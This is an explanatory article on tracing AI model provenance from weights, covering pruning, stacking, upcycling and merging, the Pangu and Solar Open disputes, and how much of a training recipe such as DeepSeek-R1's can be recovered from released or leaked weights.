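Developers often change the size of a model when they reuse it. Comparing every layer of the original model with every layer of the resized one can reveal what they changed.

Pruning removes parts of a model to make a smaller one. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and Zhang and Goldstein worked out which layers it kept. The small model's 16 layers match layers 0 to 5 of the large one, every third layer from 8 to 29, and the last two, so Meta removed layers only from the middle. Zhu and colleagues examined the 3-billion-weight version, where Meta had cut the feed-forward width from 14,336 to 8,192. The surviving neurons came from across the whole original layer rather than from one end.

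An analyst can recover these details of a developer's method from weights alone, but needs the larger model's files too. If the model being studied was leaked, those files may never have been public.

Stacking makes a model deeper by repeating layers. The Korean company Upstage built SOLAR-10.7B from the 32 layers of Mistral 7B by joining the first 24 to the last 24, so the middle 16 appear twice. Zhang and Goldstein's layer comparison recovered exactly this pattern. The repetition also shows that SOLAR was built from Mistral and not the reverse, since a 48-layer model trained from scratch would not be expected to contain 16 pairs of similar layers.

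Another route, called upcycling, turns an ordinary dense model into a mixture of experts. The developer copies the feed-forward network into several experts, keeps the attention layers and embeddings, and trains further so that the experts diverge. Alibaba made Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B this way from a model with 1.8 billion weights. The two models' embeddings match, with a p-value of 10⁻³⁶¹⁰⁴⁹ and no sign of reordering. Even without the original model, an analyst could look for upcycling by comparing the experts with each other. Copied experts may still be similar after training, which would be unexpected if each had started from its own random weights.

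Some models reuse only certain parts of another model. StripedHyena-Nous-7B combines attention with a different kind of layer, and Zhu and colleagues found that its embeddings and some of its attention matrices probably came from Mistral 7B. A single score for the whole model could easily have hidden this.

Merging, which combines the weights of two tuned models, usually requires both to come from the same base so that their neurons line up. If all the ingredients are public, an analyst can solve for the proportions:

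merged − base = α(A − base) + β(B − base)

Suppose one weight is 1.00 in the base, 1.10 in A, 0.96 in B and 1.03 in the merged model, and a second weight is 0.50, 0.48, 0.56 and 0.52 in the same four models. Each weight gives one equation, and the only solution to both is α = β = 0.5, an equal mixture. A real model gives billions of these equations, and if they broadly agree on α and β, the model was very probably merged from A and B in this way.

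### The Pangu dispute

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture of experts with 72 billion weights, on 30 June 2025. Within days, a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of upcycling it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's article, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), used a much simpler method than those above.

Yoon and colleagues computed the standard deviation of the query, key, value and output matrices in each layer. They rescaled the four resulting lists, each with one number per layer, and compared them between models. Reordering neurons doesn't change the standard deviations, and the rescaling removes the effect of multiplying all the layers by a constant.

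| Matrix | Correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |

Most pairs among the 12 models Yoon and colleagues compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The feed-forward matrices of Pangu and Qwen also had similar profiles. As a check, they showed that Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which is known to have been upcycled, had kept a profile like its parent's. Pangu has a different tokenizer from Qwen, and they guessed that Huawei had given the new tokens random embeddings.

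Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. According to The Decoder, the lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips and not continued training anyone else's model. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged using other open-source code, in line with the relevant standards. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, though archived copies remained.

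HonestAGI's method classified 99.6% of pairs correctly on LeaFBench, so it does detect real descent. But the evidence for this pair is weaker than the high correlations suggest. Each list has only a few dozen numbers, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values. Two smooth curves can correlate strongly just because both trend the same way. The numbers from 1 to 10 and their squares, for example, have a correlation of 0.97. Yoon and colleagues also found correlations between 0.4 and 0.9 within the Qwen family. If Alibaba trained any of the closest pairs separately, a similar training recipe might produce a similar profile without copied weights.

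A neuron-by-neuron comparison would be far more convincing, since a similar recipe can't put thousands of neurons in the same order. Both models' weights are public. Pangu's reported 13 trillion tokens of training would make the test harder, but Zhang and Goldstein report very strong matches even in models trained on trillions of tokens after being derived from their parents. In early 2026 they still listed Pangu as "of unclear origin", and no admission or agreed independent finding appears to have settled the dispute.

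Huawei could support its account by publishing the random seed and the program that created the initial values. A faint correlation between those values and the finished weights, like the one DePue found in other models, would be hard to explain if the model were a copy of Qwen.

### Solar Open and the normalisation weights

In January 2026 Upstage, the company behind SOLAR-10.7B, faced a similar accusation. Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the Korean company Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had built Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from Zhipu (Z.ai). The claim was sensitive because Solar Open was part of a South Korean government programme to develop models domestically. Ko's main evidence was a very high cosine similarity between the two models' normalisation weights.

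In response, Upstage showed its training records and intermediate checkpoints at a public session. Ko soon apologised for relying on that similarity without enough checking.

High similarity between two models' normalisation weights is easily mistaken for evidence that one was built from the other. These weights usually start at 1 and mostly stay positive, and two vectors of positive numbers point in roughly the same direction whatever their origin. Entries in a large matrix are positive about as often as negative, so unrelated matrices have a similarity near zero.

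Take the vectors (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) and (0.9, 1.0, 1.1). Their cosine similarity is 0.99, although the entries don't rise and fall together at all. Subtracting the average of 1 from every entry leaves (0.1, −0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0, 0.1), whose similarity is −0.5. For long, unrelated vectors with the same average and spread, the expected cosine similarity is

average² / (average² + spread²)

| Spread around an average of 1 | Expected similarity | After subtracting the average |
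|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.998 | About 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.990 | About 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.917 | About 0 |

For vectors with 4,096 entries, values in the last column would normally fall between −0.03 and 0.03. An analyst who subtracts the averages or compares each vector with one from a third model should notice the problem at once.

The same effect may explain why the unrelated models in Zeng and colleagues' figures had a similarity of around 1%, when unrelated random vectors as long as LLaMA-7B should have a similarity of about 0.001%. LLaMA's normalisation vectors hold only 266,240 of its 6.7 billion weights. But if these vectors averaged 0.4 in both models and the other weights had a typical size of 0.02, the normalisation vectors alone would add about 1.6 percentage points to the similarity.

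Normalisation weights are also poor evidence because they are easy to alter, which is why Yoon and colleagues left them out. A developer can move their scale into the next matrix without changing the model's answers. A claim of descent should rest on the large matrices. If Upstage had started from GLM-4.5-Air, the attention matrices and embeddings should have matched too, unless someone had disguised them.

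Upstage's checkpoints are a different kind of evidence because they can help show whether the model started from random weights. A model trained from scratch should look nearly random in its earliest checkpoints and develop gradually, while a copy would look trained from the beginning. A long series of checkpoints that agrees with the training logs would be harder to fake than the logs alone.

### What a shared seed shows

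Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro have the same seed, but that doesn't prove that one descends from the other, because Moonshot could have run its training program twice with that seed. Zhang and Goldstein tested this possibility by training four small models, using two seeds and two datasets, one of web pages and one of mathematics. Models with the same seed matched clearly despite learning from different data, while those with different seeds didn't match even when they had learned from the same data.

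The amount of similarity should distinguish the two explanations. If K3.1-Pro is K3 with more training, most of its large matrices should be very close to K3's. Two models trained separately for a long time from the same initial values would be much less similar. If each ended with a correlation of 0.015 with the initial values, the figure estimated earlier for a model like LLaMA-7B, and the runs had nothing else in common, their correlation with each other would be only about 0.0002. Raschka's account of K3.1-Pro implies that most of its large matrices should be very close to K3's.

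A shared seed is even weaker evidence when the models come from different companies. Two companies that picked the same common seed, used the same software and tensor sizes, and created the tensors in the same order could start from identical values without copying anything. Zhu and colleagues' test would correctly reject independence, but an accusation of theft would be wrong.

The tests also often can't show which of two models was built from the other. Neither Zhu and colleagues' method nor Zhang and Goldstein's can generally tell whether one model was built from the other or both were built from a third. Release dates help, but a company may use a model internally, or the model may leak, long before the company publishes it.

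### Training on another model's outputs

A developer can take a lot from a rival's model without copying any weights, by training a new model on its answers. This is one form of distillation, and it doesn't produce the match these tests look for. The rival's answers would be the same in any neuron order, so training on them doesn't reproduce the rival's order. The new model keeps the order set by its own random initialization.

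The word "distilled" in a model's name can mislead, however. Zhu and colleagues' second test showed that DistilGPT2 depends on GPT-2, with a value of about 10⁻⁶³. This is probably because its developers started with some of GPT-2's layers before training it to imitate GPT-2's outputs.

Researchers disagree about whether distillation counts as descent. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a report from Cisco and the company VAIL, counts formal distillation as part of a model's provenance, but not training on synthetic text alone. It also rejects statistical similarity as sufficient proof and requires official documentation, verification of the checkpoints or an authoritative outside analysis. This rule is sensible for loose similarity scores like those in the Pangu case, but a match across thousands of neurons comes close to verifying the checkpoints by itself.

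Their study of Nvidia's Nemotron models shows how comparing weights and comparing behaviour can lead to different conclusions about a model's origins. Nvidia built some Nemotron models from Qwen's weights, some from Llama's, and others from weights it had trained itself. It also used Qwen models to produce synthetic training data. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the most similar models in a large catalogue, first by weights and then by outputs, and counted how many were Qwen models each time.

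| Starting weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nvidia's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

The models that Nvidia trained from its own starting point were no closer to Qwen in their weights than the catalogue average, but they were somewhat closer in their outputs. Training on synthetic data from Qwen could explain the difference, but so could similar training text or objectives, and the catalogues used for the two comparisons contained different models. Leaked weights from such a model would give outsiders a good way to rule out that it was built from Qwen's weights, but not that it was trained on Qwen's outputs.

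## What parts of the training recipe are missing from the weights?

Tests of descent can identify the model a developer started from, but not what the developer then did to it. The table lists the steps of a modern training recipe in order, with the most that anyone appears to have publicly recovered about each from final weights.

| Part of the recipe | Best recovery so far |
|---|---|
| Data sources | Substitutes for a small tuning set, if the base model is public; hints from the tokenizer |
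| Filtering rules | None |
| Mixture of data | Rough shares for small models |
| Order of data | None for a large model |
| Optimizer and schedule | Clues to the optimizer and to the ratio of learning rate to weight decay |
| Reinforcement learning tasks and rewards | Signs that such tuning may have happened, but not the tasks or rewards |
| Infrastructure | The type of chip that generated the initial values, in some models |
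| Abandoned experiments | None |

Filtering of training data is hard to study even when a developer publishes a model openly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) notes that model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computation the filtering took. Some filters have greatly reduced what models know about biological risks, so an analyst who finds a similar gap in a model's knowledge might suspect filtering. But the developer could instead have trained the knowledge out of the model later, and even if there was a filter, the gap wouldn't show what rule it used.

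Infrastructure mostly affects how fast a training run goes, not what it computes, so DeepSeek's could not be reconstructed from the weights. We know about it because the company published code. According to *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, a thread on an open-source forum, the releases included a library for passing data between experts on different chips, another for 8-bit arithmetic, and a file system.

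Abandoned experiments are the clearest omission from the weights. A failed run has its own weights, and none of them carry over to the finished model. To learn about these runs, a thief would have to find their checkpoints, or notes about them, on the developer's servers.

### Why different recipes can end in similar weights

Weights are much too small to hold a full record of pretraining. Meta trained its largest LLaMA model on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 21 per weight. That text takes up roughly 5 terabytes, while the model's files take up only 131 gigabytes.

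Training also adds up the effects of many texts, and the total doesn't show which texts contributed. If one text would change a model's two weights by (2, 0) and another by (0, 2), together they would change the weights by (2, 2), but so would two texts that each contribute (1, 1). Swapping two neighbouring batches also makes little difference to the weights when each step is small. Two filters with different rules can produce identical models if they discard the same documents.

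Reinforcement learning hides some choices completely. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, learned with an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes several answers to each problem and a program gives each answer a reward, r. As *DAPO* (2025), a study from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, explains, GRPO then calculates

advantage = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

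The advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages an answer. Suppose two of four answers are right. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If wrong answers earn −1 instead, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, but the advantages are still +1 and −1, so both reward schemes lead to the same weights. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem has almost no effect on the model.

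Trying out candidate recipes wouldn't solve this. Each attempt would require a full training run, and even the correct recipe would produce different-looking weights if it started from a different seed.

### Searching for substitute training texts

Fine-tuning data are a better target for recovery than pretraining data because they are small compared with the model. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning, a program that runs the model, the name of the optimizer and the number of steps. The attacker has none of the fine-tuning texts, but can search a large public collection, such as Wikipedia, for texts that would train a model about as well as the originals.

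Call the base weights θ₀ and the tuned weights θ_f. The difference θ_f − θ₀ is the direction in which tuning moved the model. A small training step on a text x would move the base model in the direction −∇ℓ(x; θ₀), where ℓ is the prediction error and ∇ℓ is its gradient. The attacker can therefore score each text by

score(x) = −∇ℓ(x; θ₀) · (θ_f − θ₀)

A high score means that x would push the model the way the real data did.

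Simply taking the texts with the highest scores works badly, because they tend to be near-copies of each other. If tuning moved two weights by (1, 1), two texts with updates of (3, 1) would each score 4, and a text with an update of (0, 2) would score only 2. But the two high scorers add up to (6, 2), which points in the wrong direction, while one of them plus the low scorer gives (3, 3), which points exactly the right way. The researchers' method, SELECT, deals with this by building up a set:

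1. For a classification task, have the tuned model label every candidate text.
2. Create artificial checkpoints by blending the base and tuned weights in different proportions, as stand-ins for the missing stages of training.
3. Calculate each text's gradient at those checkpoints, using only the last layer, and compress it to 4,096 numbers.
4. Add texts one at a time so that their combined update points towards the tuned model.

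Morris and colleagues tested this on versions of GPT-2 with 355 million weights, each fine-tuned on 10,000 short texts. These models had at least 550 weights per token of fine-tuning data, whereas LLaMA was trained on far more tokens than it has weights. They selected 1,000 Wikipedia passages, trained a new model on them and measured its accuracy.

| Task | Random passages | SELECT | Real tuning data |
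|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, 4 classes | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia topics, 14 classes | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

SELECT closed almost two thirds of the gap on news but only a third on film reviews. Another test tuned Llama 3.2 models to continue ordinary text and measured perplexity, for which lower is better. On the 3-billion-weight model, SELECT reached 2.30, compared with 3.31 for random texts and 2.01 for the real data. The result on the 1-billion-weight model is less impressive, because SELECT's 2.61 was only slightly better than the 2.63 reached by choosing the texts that were easiest to predict, which requires no gradients.

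The selected texts are useful substitutes, but they don't closely resemble the originals. On a measure of distance in meaning, SELECT's news passages were 1.07 from the real data, while random passages were 1.11. In a separate check, real training texts scored about 0.69. SELECT's results improved when the public collection contained some of the real data, so it might help an analyst find a tuning set that is already online.

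The choice of text collection matters more than the attacker's knowledge of the optimizer. With film reviews as the candidates, accuracy on news topics was only 36.3%. Every combination of three optimizers, including mismatched ones, gave a perplexity between 1.97 and 2.73, compared with 3.39 or more for random texts. The tests slightly favoured the attacker because the researchers used a separate validation set to choose the best version of each retrained model.

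The biggest obstacle with a leaked model is that an analyst needs its base weights. For Miqu, they could use Llama 2, though Mistral retrained it far more heavily than these test models were tuned. A model trained from scratch starts from random weights. Recovering the seed, as DePue did for several Chinese models, would supply them, but a straight line from those weights to the finished model would probably be a poor approximation of hundreds of thousands of updates.

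### Estimating the mixture

For some purposes, the proportions of a dataset are more useful than individual texts. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates these proportions for fine-tuned models with a similar method. It blends the base and tuned weights at 15 points, measures how well sample texts from each category align with the direction of tuning, and converts the averages into each category's share of the dataset. A more accurate version learns this conversion from 32 other models tuned on known mixtures.

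They tested it on BERT, an older Google model for analysing text, and the smallest GPT-2. Each tuning set had 5,000 examples. The categories were the classes of a labelled dataset, such as four kinds of news. The table gives the average error per category in percentage points.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess equal shares | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Compare each text's prediction error before and after tuning | 6.3 | 14.1 |
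| WARP without reference models | 8.6 | 12.7 |
| WARP with reference models | 4.6 | 10.4 |

An error of 4.6 points is useful, but 10.4 is not much better than guessing. On BERT, the simple comparison of prediction errors also beat the version of WARP that needs no reference models. Surprisingly, real checkpoints saved during tuning worked worse than the artificial ones, giving errors of 7.4 and 12.1 points even with reference models. Huang and colleagues think the real path is noisier. If so, a thief who also took the intermediate checkpoints would gain little from them for this purpose.

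WARP needs a complete list of categories and samples from each. Huang and colleagues haven't tested it on large language models, which go through several stages of tuning with different objectives.

Pretraining mixtures are harder to recover because there is no base model to subtract. Wolanowsky and colleagues built a meta-model that can estimate them, but only for transformers with 90,000 to 150,000 weights, trained on Shakespeare, children's stories and Wikipedia. Its average error was about 12 percentage points, compared with about 20 for meta-models that ignored the network's structure. Removing the embedding and output matrices made the estimates worse, so those matrices contained some of the evidence.

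### Memorised text

Most attempts to recover a language model's training data have instead involved prompting the model until it repeats a memorised passage. This can reveal the exact wording, and often requires only ordinary paid access. But it finds only memorised passages, which may be a small and unrepresentative part of the data. SELECT describes the overall effect of the data, but the texts it returns are not the original ones.

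*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) combines the two approaches, using reinforcement learning to detect and reconstruct training texts. Earlier tests only measured how the model responded, and the new method consistently beat them on data from pretraining through post-training. The paper concludes that weights encode more about the data than earlier methods revealed. However, detecting that a particular text was in the data does not provide a list of the sources or explain why the developer chose them.

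### What DeepSeek-R1's weights and paper left out

Outsiders struggled to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's training even though DeepSeek published a paper along with the weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes four stages. DeepSeek first tuned its V3 base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. Next it had the model generate many answers, kept the best, and used them for another round of supervised tuning. A second round of reinforcement learning made the model more helpful and less harmful.

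*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, adds that the first round of reinforcement learning used only fixed rules, such as checking the answer. The second added rewards from a neural network trained on preferences. An analyst with only the files could have subtracted V3's weights from R1's, but would have seen only the combined change from all four stages. Nearly everything outsiders knew about the order of the stages, the algorithm and the rewards therefore came from the paper.

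About a week after DeepSeek-R1's release, Hugging Face started a project to rebuild the missing parts of the training recipe. The launch post, *Open-R1*, lists what the DeepSeek-R1 paper left open: how DeepSeek collected its reasoning data, the training code and best hyperparameters, and the trade-offs between computation and data. A talk by a Hugging Face researcher, *DeepSeek-R1 and the Rise of Open Large Reasoning Models* (Tunstall, 2025), adds the verifiers, which are the programs that check answers.

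Hugging Face's *Open R1* project had three steps. The first was to copy DeepSeek's "distilled" models, which are smaller models tuned on R1's answers. The second was to reproduce R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning alone, and the third was to reproduce the full training sequence from base model to finished model. The project's code page marks only the first step as complete, in May 2025.

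For that step, the team collected 350,000 checked solutions written by R1 and used them to tune a 7-billion-weight Qwen model. The result was close to DeepSeek's own model of that size.

| Test | Open-R1's model | DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500, mathematics | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 39.4 | 37.4 |

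Small differences in these scores mean little. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and in another run Hugging Face measured 50.8 for DeepSeek's model, compared with the 55.5 DeepSeek had reported. DeepSeek didn't specify in its paper how many answers per problem it averaged for each test.

The team succeeded without recovering DeepSeek's data by using R1's weights to generate new data. This took a lot of compute because the answers averaged 6,000 tokens. According to Hugging Face's *Open-R1: Update #1*, generating them efficiently required 32 H100 chips.

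Other groups did the same with very different datasets. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares the results, including these for Qwen models with 32 billion weights.

| Tuning set | Examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own | 800,000 | 72.6 |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7 |
| Light-R1, mathematics only | about 79,000 | 73.0 |
| LIMO, mathematics only | 817 | 57.1 |

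The top three scores are practically the same, although the largest of the three datasets is about 18 times the size of the smallest. A model's score is therefore very weak evidence of its recipe. The starting models also differed, since Light-R1 and LIMO used a version of Qwen that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions.

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was harder to reproduce. *DAPO* applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B and scored 30 on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reached 47 with the same base model. *DAPO* then added techniques one by one.

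| Change, added to those above it | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Penalise very long answers gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight, however long the answer | 42 |
| Drop problems where all answers are right or all are wrong | 50 |

Some of these changes are tiny. The third row raises one limit from 0.2 to 0.28, so a token with a probability of 1% can rise to 1.28% in an update instead of 1.2%. Without this change, the model's answers soon became almost identical and it stopped exploring. No known method can recover such a limit from the finished weights.

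*DAPO* suggests that DeepSeek's paper left out critical details. That is plausible, since other groups also had trouble reproducing its results, but DeepSeek may also have used better training problems. The DAPO team eventually beat DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps, so outsiders could rediscover enough of the know-how to match DeepSeek within about two months of R1's release.

### What the recipe is worth to a rival

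One view is that leaked weights do little to help a capable rival build better models. Most developers already use similar transformers and a few related optimizers, so their advantage must lie mainly in data, experiments and know-how. The *DAPO* results are good evidence for this, because the base model and basic algorithm were public, yet the remaining details raised the score from 30 to 50.

Studies of algorithmic progress give a sense of how much methods are worth overall. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models lag 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. The RAND report estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, if missing methods caused the whole lag, an open developer would need about 1.7 to 2.8 times as much computation to match a closed one. But the eight-month figure covers improvements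 of every kind, including some that tensor shapes would reveal, so it can't isolate the value of the methods that stay hidden after a leak.

The opposing view is that a few visible design details can save a rival a lot of money, because a finished model contains the options that survived the developer's experiments. If a rival would otherwise have tested ten attention designs, each at 2% of the cost of a full run, copying the developer's choice would save a fifth of that cost. DeepSeek's latent attention is worth copying because it needs a much smaller cache, but other companies could also read about it in DeepSeek's papers and code. Someone with only the tensors would know that the design worked, but not which learning rates or precautions it needed.

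A rival can also build on stolen weights without understanding how the developer made them. By May 2025, according to Tunstall, people had made about 2,500 derivatives of R1 and its related models. A thief can also use a stolen model to train others, so the RAND report's point that a thief with weights gets only that model is a little too narrow. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen's 32-billion-weight model, the model scored 47 on AIME 2024. The same model scored 72.6 when tuned on R1's answers instead, and outsiders matched that score without the recipe.

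A rival doesn't always need the weights for this, since it can collect answers through paid access. Weights matter more when the developer hides the model's reasoning or limits how much customers can generate. They are also most useful to a rival that is well behind. A company already at R1's level in early 2025 would have learned little from R1's answers, and would have needed better data and rewards to go further.
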